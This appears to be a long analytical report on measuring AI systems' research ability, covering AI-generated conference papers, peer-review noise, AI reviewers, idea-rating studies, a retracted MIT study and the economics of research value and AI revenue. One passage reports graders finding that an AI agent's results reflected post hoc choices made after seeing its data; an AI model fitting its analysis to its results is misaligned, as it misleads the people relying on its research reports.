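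Some of this growth is real progress. STOC's committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, even for authors who don't understand the problem or why it matters. It also expects many more mediocre papers. The 1,665 papers include both kinds, and nobody can tell the proportions without reading them.

The committee has tried to restore some of the effort and risk involved in submitting a paper. It limits each author to five papers and publishes all submissions under their authors' names. Authors must disclose any substantial use of AI and, according to STOC's call for papers, record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. The video shows whether at least one author understands the result, which the paper alone no longer does. But these rules make STOC less useful for measuring AI, because the limit hides how many papers people could have produced,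 and reviewers who see the names may favour authors they have heard of.

ICLR limits each author to 20 papers. Its chairs complain in *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* that AI can generate "paper-shaped objects" for people who cannot verify the main claims. Each author may also submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. About 20% of the 2026 submissions were of this kind. The organisers rejected a quarter of them without review, and reviewers accepted the rest at about half the rate for papers by committee members. The chairs add that many were excellent, so authors' qualifications are only a rough guide to a paper's quality.

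Software can estimate how much of a paper AI wrote. NeurIPS (2026) ran an AI detector on submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a view. The detector flagged every passage in 28.2% of them, up from 8.2% a year earlier. In a control sample of 159 papers from 2022, before ChatGPT, no paper had half its text flagged. The chairs rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, for breaking a rule that people must write the papers, and demanded evidence from authors in 123 other cases. A detector can't determine who had the ideas, so it may not distinguish a careful scientist who dictates findings to a chatbot from someone who typed a one-line request.

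Reviewers are supposed to remove the weak papers, but even reviewers who never get worse let more of them through when submissions multiply. Suppose they accept 80% of good papers and 10% of weak ones:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good papers submitted | 200 | 250 |
| Weak papers submitted | 600 | 1,415 |
| Good papers accepted | 160 | 200 |
| Weak papers accepted | 60 | about 142 |
| Share of accepted papers that are good | 73% | 59% |

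Accepted papers rise by 55% in this example and good research by only 25%. In reality, reviewers with twice as many papers to read would probably also make more mistakes.

### An AI system's paper at a workshop

The Japanese company Sakana AI tested whether its system, The AI Scientist, could get a paper past human reviewers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes the result. The system proposes ideas, discards any that are too close to published work, writes and runs code for experiments, and writes up the results as a paper.

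Lu and colleagues submitted three papers generated by an AI system to an ICLR 2025 workshop on the limitations of deep learning. They gave the system only the workshop's theme and did not edit the papers, but they selected the most promising outputs by hand at every stage. They chose the final three based on whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and whether the formatting was right. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which ones.

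One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the highest-scoring paper if Lu and colleagues had not withdrawn it, as they had planned to do with any AI paper. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and Lu and colleagues thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

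They argue that selecting the papers by hand affected only the cost, because the system would have produced the same three without it, along with many others. This is a fair defence of the claim that the system can write an acceptable paper, but not of a claim about productivity, which depends on all the output. If the staff had chosen the three from 30 candidates and the other 27 were worthless, the success rate would be one in 30.

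Three papers are also too few to estimate how good the system is. If each paper had a 70% chance of acceptance, like the average submission to the workshop, exactly one of the three would be accepted 19% of the time. If each had a 10% chance, this would happen 24% of the time. The result therefore hardly distinguishes an average workshop author from a poor one. The systems of late 2026 are much stronger, but a claim about one of them based on a single accepted paper has the same weakness.

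### Two committees, one paper

Another reason a single acceptance is weak evidence is that reviewers disagree a great deal. NeurIPS has twice measured this disagreement by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same 882 papers. They reached different decisions on 23% of the papers. The committees accepted 22.7% on average, so if both had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35%. Each committee rejected roughly half the papers that the other accepted, much as in the first experiment in 2014. They agreed even less about the best work. One nominated 29 papers for special presentations and the other 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

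Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, traced the disagreement in the 2014 experiment, which they had organised, to individual reviewers. They divided each score into three parts:

score = quality on which reviewers agree + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own opinion of the paper

Once they had corrected for leniency, shared judgement and personal opinion each explained about half of the variation in scores.

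Someone who can produce many papers with little effort can exploit the inconsistency of peer review. When two committees reviewed the same papers in 2021, a paper that one had rejected had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other. With ten such papers, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.851¹⁰, or about 80%. A company could then truthfully announce that its AI had published at a leading conference. The share of its submissions that reviewers accepted would be much more informative, provided the company reported every submission.

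Even the part of a score that reviewers agree on may not reflect a paper's later influence. Cortes and Lawrence counted citations seven years later and found no significant correlation with scores among the 414 accepted papers they could trace. Among rejected papers, most of which appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to be cited more. They concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. Acceptance of an AI system's papers is therefore better evidence that the system avoids obvious faults than that it does important research.

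### AI systems as reviewers

Human reviewers are scarce, so developers increasingly have AI systems grade papers written by other AI systems. Lu and colleagues built such a reviewer and found that it predicted ICLR's decisions about as well as one human committee predicted another's. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 66% on papers from 2025, the same as the figure for human committees at NeurIPS.

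However, the AI reviewer was far more lenient than the human committee. It accepted 52% of rejected papers and turned down 17% of accepted ones. The human committee accepted 17% of the papers that the other committee had rejected and turned down 52% of those the other had accepted. The AI reviewer's leniency matters a great deal when most of the papers it sees are weak.

Another AI program, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, seems to have the same fault. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that it recommended accepting 76% of a sample of papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of a sample that ICLR had rejected. ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions, so at these rates the program would recommend accepting roughly 60% of all submissions.

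In September, *ScientistTwo* (2026) reported that the AI system of that name wrote papers that scored higher on average than accepted papers at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. The Stanford program approved 72.1% of the system's papers, compared with 60% of human submissions and 76% of accepted ones, though the two studies behind these figures may have treated borderline verdicts differently. ScientistTwo is clearly better than its predecessors, since the program approved none of their papers. Only human reviewers could show whether it has also overtaken the average author at these conferences. A developer can also run an AI reviewer on draft after draft until it approves one, which isn't possible with a human committee.

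AI reviewers are more useful for finding faults than for deciding what to publish. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists compared AI and human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On nearly half the papers, they judged the review by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at least as good as the top-rated human review. AI reviewers raised significant problems more often than people did, but they were also wrong more often. The AAAI conference gave each of its 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review, all within a day. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that authors and committee members preferred these to human reviews for technical accuracy and suggestions. AI reviewers seem to have more trouble with novelty. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that they focus on technical validity and pay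 less attention to novelty than experts do.

AI writes some of the peer reviews that are supposed to come from humans. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an industry estimate that about 21% of ICLR's 2026 reviews were written entirely by AI. When a conference accepts an AI system's paper, the decision may therefore partly reflect another AI system's review.

### Research ideas before and after the work

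Researchers can also ask experts to rate AI's work without a conference. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford ran a blind comparison of research ideas about language models, involving more than 100 researchers. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the study's AI system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The experts rated the AI's ideas as significantly more novel than those of human specialists. Many people took this as a sign that AI had become more creative than researchers.

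The ideas, however, were only proposals. In a follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each one an idea to carry out, without saying where it came from. The researchers spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. Fifty-eight experts then reviewed the papers and code, also blind. Scores ran from 1 to 10:

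| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas went from ahead to behind on every measure, and their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. But with only 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas, the final human lead could easily be due to chance. The lead becomes statistically significant on most measures if every review counts as a separate observation, but four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about the quality of human and AI ideas in general.

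The drop is more likely to reflect the difficulty of judging proposals than careless execution. Experts reading a proposal have to guess whether it will work, and a language model is good at making a method sound promising. The first ratings predicted the later ones poorly, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to turn out somewhat less exciting than the other AI ideas. The people who worked on AI ideas did spend fewer hours on them, 94 against 113, but reviewers rated their code just as highly and thought they had followed the original ideas equally well.

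The ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the scores can't be applied to current systems. The finding about the experts is more likely to still apply, because they would also have to guess about proposals from a newer model.

### What newer studies find

*HindSight* (2026) evaluated 200 AI-generated ideas without carrying them out, by checking whether they matched papers that researchers published later. Ideas that an AI judge rated as more novel were less likely to match a later paper, with a correlation of −0.29. The judge may have been rewarding ideas that only sounded new. But the test also penalises real originality, since an idea far ahead of its field would match nothing for years.

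*Ideation Arena* (2026) gathered more than 6,000 blind comparisons in which active researchers chose between two AI-generated ideas. Fourteen AI models judged the same kind of material, and their judgments often differed from the researchers', especially on feasibility. The comparisons show which AI system has better ideas, but they include no human ideas, so they can't show whether any system outperforms people.

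Studies of finished papers give conflicting results. In *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026), ten experts read 20 manuscripts without knowing which were by AI, and rated the AI's work as comparable to papers from established medical imaging conferences. In a study by Kirgis and colleagues, graders found much more serious faults and rejected both papers by an AI agent. One grader wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices", meaning choices the agent made after seeing its experimental results.

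The difference probably comes from the tasks. All the medical manuscripts concerned one well-defined problem, detecting a diabetic eye disease in photographs, where success means classifying more images correctly. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide what would count as an answer. Both studies are also small, and twenty manuscripts from several sources are too few to detect a moderate difference in quality.

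### Building a better panel

A panel of experts can still provide good evidence if its organisers avoid the faults of these studies. They should first blind the reviewers, who may be harsher or kinder to work they know is by AI. Blinding seems achievable. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reports that 63 university lecturers correctly identified only 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones, when guessing would have given 50%. A full paper contains more clues than a short extract, so organisers should ask reviewers at the end to guess who wrote each paper, and treat the blinding as failed if most guess correctly.

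The panel also needs human work on the same questions, produced to the same deadline and selected in the same way. Published papers are a poor comparison group because editors have already rejected the failures. If a company submits the best three of an AI system's 30 papers, the human researchers should also be able to submit their best three of 30.

Reviewers should judge finished work, including the code and data. This takes a lot of work, because a panel needs many projects to detect a realistic difference. In Si and colleagues' study, individual overall scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If half of that variation is the reviewer's own opinion, as Cortes and Lawrence found, and four people review each project, the study would have needed about 70 projects on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.56 points, the size of the final human lead.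 At 103 hours each, the 140 projects would take about 14,000 hours, or seven years for one person. Twenty reviewers per project would reduce the number only to about 60 a side, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between projects.

Finally, someone should check the results later, because a panel can find a paper convincing even if its findings are wrong. Other laboratories have to test the findings, as biologists began to do when they tried Co-Scientist's drug suggestions on leukaemia cells. Organisers could return to every paper after three years, including those the panel disliked, and record which findings others had repeated or used. Citations alone would be a poor substitute, since AI can add references as easily as it adds papers.

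### A study that fitted expectations

Even a careful panel can miss a problem with the data. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper on how an AI tool affected a materials laboratory at a large American company. According to The Decoder's summary, the paper claimed that the company employed more than 1,000 researchers, and that teams with the tool discovered 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations than teams without it.

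This looked like almost ideal evidence because it followed real scientists' work from discovery to product. *The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered it, according to Futurism's *More than just embarrassing*. The economists David Autor and Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, praised it.

Digital Watch's *Integrity concerns prompt MIT to reject AI innovation study* reports that a computer scientist from outside MIT then raised concerns about the research. Acemoglu and Autor took their own doubts to the university, which began a confidential review in early February 2025. In May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv and from the journal considering it, and said that the paper's author had left the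 university. MIT did not disclose the outcome of the review, citing student privacy laws.

Readers may have trusted the numbers partly because they were plausible. The reported gains were largest for materials, smaller for patents and smallest for products, as one would expect if AI helps most with the earliest steps. The paper also claimed that the scientists had become less satisfied with their work, so both optimists about AI and people who worry about automation found what they expected and had little reason to check the data.

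The likelihood ratio shows how much a small risk of bad data matters. If a sound study would report large gains 80% of the time when AI really helped and 5% of the time when it didn't, the ratio is 16. If there is also a 10% chance that the data are unreliable, and an unreliable study would report large gains 90% of the time whether or not AI helped, the ratio falls to 6. Even an infinitely large sample would raise it only to 11, because more data of the same kind can't remove doubts about where they came from. Similar results from a second company, with records that outsiders could inspect, would have been far more valuable than more detail about the first.

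MIT's announcement removes a reason to believe that AI helps materials scientists, but it is not evidence that AI fails to help them. Acemoglu and Autor said they were speaking publicly because the paper was already influencing projections of what AI would do for science, even though no journal had published it.

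## How scientific contribution and economic value are related

Economic value seems to offer a way to judge research without relying on reviewers. Someone who admires an AI company's discoveries may point to its sales, while a sceptic may doubt the discoveries are important because nobody is selling anything based on them. Both assume that scientific contribution and economic value go together.

Economists have argued for decades about how closely economic value follows scientific contribution. Some hold that important science tends to make money eventually, because customers want things that work and better knowledge makes more things work. Others think the link is too loose and slow for that, because the discoverer is often not the one who profits, the profit may come a generation later, and plenty of money comes from work of no scientific interest.

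Hardly anyone denies that science has made the world richer. The harder question, and the one people disagree about more, is whether we can infer scientific contribution from economic value alone.

### Who receives the value

The social value of a discovery is its total benefit to everyone over time, with later benefits counted for less because people would rather have things sooner. Its private value is the part that goes to whoever paid for the research. In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), the economist Richard Nelson used this distinction to explain why companies do too little basic research, meaning research with no particular product in mind. A company compares the cost of research with its private value, even though most of the benefit may go to other people.

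In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) explained why appropriability, the discoverer's share of the value, is low for knowledge. Copying information costs almost nothing, so the first buyer can resell it and compete with the seller. Even the first sale is difficult, because buyers can't judge what information is worth until they see it, and then they no longer need to pay for it.

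Patents solve only part of the problem. In Arrow's example, someone discovers that a certain metal resists heat. A patent might let the discoverer charge people who use the metal. It is much harder to charge a second inventor who is inspired to test related metals, or everyone who benefits from what that inventor finds. The problem is worst for basic research, because its main users are other researchers.

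Arrow also showed that inventors capture a smaller share of the value of major inventions than of minor ones, even if they can set any royalty. Suppose factories make a part for $10 and sell 2 million a year at that price, and each dollar off the price would sell another million. An inventor who cuts the cost to $9 can charge a royalty of $1 per part. The price stays at $10, and the inventor collects the whole gain of $2 million a year. If the invention instead cuts the cost to $2, the most profitable royalty is $5 per part. The price falls to $7 and sales rise to 5 million, so the inventor earns $25 million a year and customers gain another $10.5 million. The major invention is worth almost 18 times as much as the minor one but earns only 12.5 times as much, so comparing their earnings gives the right order but understates the difference in value.

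In 2004 William Nordhaus of Yale estimated that innovators keep about 2.2% of the total value they create, based on data on the American economy outside farming from 1948 to 2001. By his estimate, they capture around 7% at first, and competition then erodes those profits by about 20% a year. At 2.2%, the innovator behind a discovery worth $10 billion would keep $220 million, and the remaining $9.78 billion would go to other people, mostly consumers.

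Ranking discoveries by profit can put them in the wrong order because innovators keep different shares of the social value they create. A company that keeps 10% of a $1 billion discovery earns $100 million, while one that keeps 0.1% of a $10 billion discovery earns $10 million. If every innovator kept exactly 2.2%, profits could still be used as evidence despite the small share, because multiplying them by about 45 would give the social value.

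### The return on all research together

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid the question of who gets what by comparing all research spending with all economic growth. They imagine that the United States stops research for one year and then resumes where it left off. The country saves a year's research spending, but it reaches every later level of income a year late. This gives:

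benefit per dollar = (growth rate ÷ discount rate) ÷ (research spending ÷ national income)

With income per person growing at 1.8% a year, a discount rate of 5% and research spending at 2.7% of national income, each dollar of research brings about $13.30 of benefits in today's money ((0.018 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 0.027 ≈ 13.3). The calculation includes failed projects, because it counts all research spending. It excludes sales that one company takes from another, because these don't raise national income.

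The baseline assumes that research causes all growth in income per person and that it pays off at once. Jones and Summers recalculate the return under less generous assumptions, changing one at a time:

| Change to the baseline | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | $13.30 |
| Discount rate of 7% | $9.50 |
| Benefits start after 10 years | $8.10 |
| Benefits start after 20 years | $4.90 |
| Costs include companies' net investment in buildings and equipment | $5.30 |
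| Costs include all growth in capital per worker | $4.00 |

Other omissions make the benefits of research look smaller than they are. National income leaves out much of the value of better health, as well as what other countries gain from American research.

The most vulnerable assumption is that research causes all growth. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, attributes only about 20% of past growth in labour productivity to research. If research caused only a fifth of growth, the baseline return falls to about $2.70 per dollar, which is much lower but still good.

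Even the highest of these figures is an average over all research, so it can't show whether the best science earns the most. The average would be the same if half of all projects were worthless and the other half were worth twice as much. It also doesn't measure the return on additional research. If an AI system doubles the number of projects in a field by adding less promising ones, the new projects may return far less than the existing ones.

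### From papers to patents

To test whether better science is worth more, researchers have to follow individual results into industry. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones did this in 2017 by tracing citations among 4.8 million American patents and 32 million papers. They found that 80% of the papers cited at least once connected to a later patent, and 61% of the patents connected to an earlier paper.

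Most of these connections are indirect. A patent may cite an earlier patent that cites a paper, which builds on another paper. Linked papers and patents were typically two to four citations from the other domain, and a citation doesn't always mean that anyone learned anything. In a 2000 survey of about 380 American inventors, Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty found that roughly half of the citations between patents reflected no real flow of knowledge. If every citation independently had a 50% chance of reflecting a real flow, only one in eight chains of three citations would do so at every link. The 80% figure therefore shows that science and technology are closely connected, but not that four papers in five led to something useful.

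In *Science quality and the value of inventions*, Poege, Harhoff and colleagues (2019) examined whether patents are more likely to cite high-quality papers directly. They matched 43 million papers with 4.8 million groups of related patents, and ranked the papers by how often other scientists cited them in the first three years. Patents almost never cited papers from the bottom half of the ranking, but they cited about 40% of papers around the top 1% and about 80% of those in the top 0.01%. This overlap is striking because scientists and inventors choose papers for different purposes.

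Poege and colleagues then compared the patents themselves, adjusting for technical field and year:

| Average value of a patent | Cites no science | Cites the bottom 10% of science | Cites the top 10% of science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations by later American patents | 5.1 | 4.9 | 10.2 |
| Stock-market estimate ($ million) | 13.3 | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| Inventors' estimate (€ million) | 11.9 | 8.3 | 24.5 |

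One study concludes that patents based on the best science are twice as valuable as those based on the weakest. This rests mainly on citations by later patents, which measure influence on other inventors, not income. The stock-market estimate, based on how a company's share price moved when it received the patent, shows a gap of only a third. The inventors' estimates show a threefold gap, but they cover only 227 patents in the top group and 349 in the bottom one. Both monetary estimates measure what a patent is worth to its owner, which may have little to do with its value to everyone else.

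In *Standing on the shoulders of science*, Krieger, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2024) found that patents that directly cited a scientific paper were worth 5.0% to 18.3% more than patents from the same company that did not. They compared patents within the same company because a well-run company might use better science and also make more money from everything it does. The range is wide because companies often receive several patents on one day, and nobody can tell which of them moved the share price.

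Krieger and colleagues found that the premium is larger at companies that employ scientists as inventors or do their own research. Many other companies apparently can't make use of a paper even though they are free to read it. This could explain why competition doesn't remove the premium, as sceptics have good theoretical reason to expect when scientists publish their results.

None of this shows that good science causes valuable inventions. Poege and colleagues call their results descriptive, and the characteristics of the patent's applicant explain about a third of the correlation. *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (Nelson, 2006) suggests another reason why scientific contribution and economic value might be correlated. In 1959 Nelson had assumed that basic researchers take little interest in applications, but the history of the transistor changed his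 mind. At Bell Laboratories, William Shockley's team built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Explaining how it worked led Shockley to new theory and a Nobel Prize.

In that case the technology came first and the science followed. Nelson adds that most modern research, including at universities, is in fields defined by practical problems, such as cancer or new materials. Scientists and companies may move into the same promising areas, which would produce a correlation even if the companies learned nothing from the best papers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the result hardly changed when Poege and colleagues compared patents within narrower technical fields.

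### Predicting a single result

A reliable difference between averages can be almost useless for judging one discovery. The sample sizes and standard errors that Poege and colleagues report imply that patents' stock-market values have a standard deviation of between $55 million and $59 million within the top and bottom groups. The averages of the two groups differ by only $4.2 million. Someone would need about 2,900 patents from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. An AI company with one patented discovery therefore can't learn much about the discovery's commercial prospects from the quality of the science behind it.

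Inferring scientific contribution from economic value is even harder. About 40% of papers in the top 1% are cited in a patent, compared with roughly 5% of all other papers. A patent citation is therefore evidence of quality, with a likelihood ratio of about 8. But because top papers are rare by definition, they make up only about 8% of the papers that patents cite, so a paper with a commercial use is still unlikely to be in the top 1%.

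These correlations may also be weaker for research done with AI. Both studies use patents from 2012 or earlier and measure scientific quality or novelty in ways that suit human authors. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that researchers who adopt language models post between 24% and 89% more preprints, depending on their field and background. AI-assisted work is also receiving a growing share of citations, but its measured novelty has not risen similarly. If citations become easier to get without good science, they will be a poorer guide to the value of the inventions that follow.

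Castellacci and colleagues argue that researchers are usually rewarded with career advancement rather than profit, and that hiring committees count papers and citations. An author who uses AI to write more papers gains personally even if the extra papers add no knowledge to the field. Appropriability in universities can therefore exceed 100%, meaning that a paper can benefit its author more than it benefits everyone else.

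### A theorem, a database, a drug and a secret

An important scientific result may earn little or no money. The Riemann hypothesis was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics until Levent Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's Claude in November 2026, but no known product depends on the proof. Anyone can use the theorem for free, and its practical value may stay at zero or become enormous over centuries. Jones and Summers give the example of calculus, which people have used since the seventeenth century, though its inventors collected almost none of the value. A theorem's lack of income is not evidence for or against its importance.

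Google DeepMind could have earned money directly from AlphaFold, but it chose to give away much of the output. A free database offers AlphaFold's predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, and a laboratory that finds the shape it needs there may save months of experiments. The database has no sales, yet Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, received a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024 for AlphaFold.

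The same line of research may still become very profitable elsewhere. Hassabis also founded Isomorphic Labs, which according to The Economist has developed its own successor to AlphaFold 3 and has 17 candidate molecules under development. Isomorphic will start to see a financial return if pharmaceutical companies turn some of them into medicines. That income will depend on clinical trials and on what Isomorphic keeps to itself, as well as on the original discovery. AlphaFold's contribution to biology will be just as large if all 17 molecules fail.

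The heartburn drug Nexium brought in about $5 billion a year at its peak but involved only modest new science. AstraZeneca already sold Prilosec, a mixture of two mirror-image forms of the same molecule. As Prilosec's patent protection was running out, the company began selling one of the two forms alone as Nexium. Producing the pure form took some clever chemistry, and some patients may have benefited from better control of stomach acid. But doctors already knew that the mixture worked, and biologists knew why. The size of Nexium's sales mostly reflected the new patents and successful marketing.

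A trading firm's secret method can be worth more to its owner than to society. If a firm earns $500 million a year by predicting share prices a few seconds ahead, and $450 million of this comes from traders on the other side of its deals, the method creates at most $50 million of new value. Arrow points out that, without legal protection, the only way to keep a monopoly on information is to use it oneself. The firm therefore publishes nothing, so nobody else can check its mathematics or build on it, however brilliant it is.

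The trading firm's profits would still be evidence of ability. Many talented people compete for such profits, so a system that kept winning them would have to be better than its rivals at something difficult. An AI system could show that it outperforms human researchers at finding patterns in prices while contributing almost nothing to science. Similarly, AI companies' secret training methods may make a lot of money and reflect excellent research, but outside scientists learn little from them until someone publishes or rediscovers them.

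These four cases show that a discovery's importance cannot be inferred from its income without knowing whether anyone could own it or wanted to charge for it. They do not refute the general link between scientific contribution and economic value, because one could as easily choose cases that support it. Radio came out of Heinrich Hertz's work on electromagnetic waves, and Herbert Boyer, who co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech, had helped to develop the science it used.

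### Years between a paper and a product

How soon research produces economic returns depends mostly on how close to a product it starts. In estimates that Jones and Summers collect from several decades of studies, companies typically introduce a product about three years after the research and development behind it. On average, six years pass between a scientific paper and the patent application that cites it directly. A 1990 study found a lag of about 20 years between academic research and higher productivity in the industries that use it.

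In the United States, 63% of research spending goes to developing products, 20% to applied research and 17% to basic research. Weighting their respective delays of 3, 6 and 20 years by these shares gives an average of 6.5 years. Jones and Summers consider 10 years a conservative estimate for all research together.

Even the direct evidence probably understates the delay. Ahmadpoor and Jones started from patents and worked back to papers, so their six-year average includes only papers that have already been used. A theorem from 1990 that first becomes useful in 2050 can't yet raise the average.

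Delay lowers the present value of a discovery. Jones and Summers multiply the benefits by:

e^(−net discount rate × years of delay)

The net discount rate is the ordinary discount rate minus the economic growth rate, because the same percentage improvement is worth more in a larger economy. At a net rate of 5%, benefits worth $10 billion if they arrive immediately are worth $3.7 billion if they arrive after 20 years. If the innovator keeps 2.2%, its share falls from $220 million to $81 million.

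The innovator may do even worse than this, because a patent normally lasts 20 years from filing. A company that patents a basic finding immediately could lose its protection just as the first products reach the market. Long delays therefore reduce the share of the value that the innovator captures, as well as the present value. This fits another finding by Poege and colleagues, that patents are more valuable when they build on recent papers, especially very good ones.

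The length of the delay matters more than the discount when judging AI. If the discoveries of 2026 follow the historical pattern, most of their economic effects will arrive in the 2030s and 2040s. Suppose an important theorem has a 1% chance of leading to a product within three months, and an unimportant one has a 0.1% chance. The likelihood ratio of seeing no product is then 99 ÷ 99.9, or about 0.99, so if October's theorems have earned nothing by December, that is almost no evidence against their importance. AI companies' current revenue is also poor evidence of recent scientific contribution, since it can hardly come from discoveries they made a few weeks ago.

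Some discoveries produce economic value much faster than others. A company that finds a cheaper way to train AI models can use it in its next training run, without first needing a factory, a clinical trial or a customer. Because the company uses the discovery itself, it can keep the method secret and keep much of the benefit. If AI research by AI systems has a visible economic effect soon, it is more likely to come from such improvements than from physics or biology.

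### Why AI companies do science

AI companies sell their systems to accountants without opening accounting firms, but in science they also use their own systems to make discoveries. In October 2026, The Economist attributed this difference to three motives, prestige, profit and better models, and considered the last probably the most important.

Hassabis told The Economist that he wanted to understand the universe, and that practical uses were almost secondary. Mark Chen of OpenAI said that many of the company's researchers used to be scientists or mathematicians and still want to make discoveries. People at these companies may well be sincere. A famous result also impresses customers and helps with recruiting, and the company gets those benefits even if it gives the result away.

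Isomorphic Labs is the clearest example of the profit motive. Its molecules are meant to be sold as medicines, so its eventual income will be a reasonable, though very late, test of whether its AI helps find drugs. Income can't provide the same test for a company that publishes theorems for free.

AI companies have a reason to do science even if their discoveries never make money, because scientific problems can help them test and improve their models. Developers are running out of tests that are hard enough. The best models now score a little over 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions meant to be about as hard as a test of knowledge can be. Unsolved problems are harder, and developers can also train models on the ones with checkable answers. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science team, calls science and mathematics a "playground" for driving innovation in AI.

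Some people suspect that OpenAI's October manuscripts were a by-product of such training. If they are right, the theorems had already served their commercial purpose before anyone outside the company read them. OpenAI would capture their private value by selling a better model, often to customers who may never have heard of the problems it solved, and it would be impossible to separate that income from the rest.

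Economists have long asked why companies pay for basic research when others can use the results. AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* summarises a 1990 paper by Nathan Rosenberg, who saw such research as a very long-term investment and noted that companies often made basic discoveries by accident while working on something practical. Nelson argued in 1959 that companies with many kinds of products are best placed to do basic research, because they are more likely to have a use for whatever they discover. A company with a general AI model fits this description unusually well. If training on mathematics makes the model reason better about everything, the company can profit from the improvement across all its customers, whereas an improvement confined to mathematics would bring it only prestige and some theorems.

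Erdil and Barnett doubt that science will be the main source of AI's economic value. Their Epoch AI article, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, responds to the view that AI will change the economy mainly by speeding up research, which they attribute to Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, among others. They argue that a researcher's job takes much more than reasoning, including the ability to work independently, handle images and other material besides text, and keep track of a long project. They conclude that an AI system that could do all of this could also do most other jobs, which together are worth far more than research.

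If Erdil and Barnett are right, even a company whose AI did outstanding science would earn most of its money from ordinary work, so its income would be weak evidence of what the AI had discovered. But their argument also suggests that income can be evidence of research ability. If research and ordinary work depend on the same abilities, a system that earns a great deal by doing whole jobs well probably has some of the abilities that research needs, even if it has never discovered anything.

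## What the revenue of AI companies shows about research ability

OpenAI and Anthropic are the best companies for testing whether revenue is evidence of research ability, because most of their revenue comes from selling access to their own AI models. Google also makes money from its models, but much of it comes through products such as search. Epoch AI's revenue estimates exclude the value that models add to a company's own products, which it notes may be much larger at Google DeepMind than sales to outside customers.

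### Two companies, two ways of counting

The headline figure for both OpenAI and Anthropic is annualised revenue, or run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's at more than $40 billion in August 2026 and Anthropic's at about $65 billion at the end of July. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue very rarely double it in a year, but the two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025.

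| Date | Annualised revenue of both companies | Growth per year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7-fold |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5-fold |
| End of October 2026 | about $131 billion | about 3-fold |

The October total combines two later figures. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion as of 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, according to Forlini's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (2026). Threefold annual growth would still be extraordinary for almost any other company, but it is less than half the pace of early 2026. You and Bye had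 already seen signs of a slowdown. The total nearly doubled in the first quarter, then took about four months to double again.

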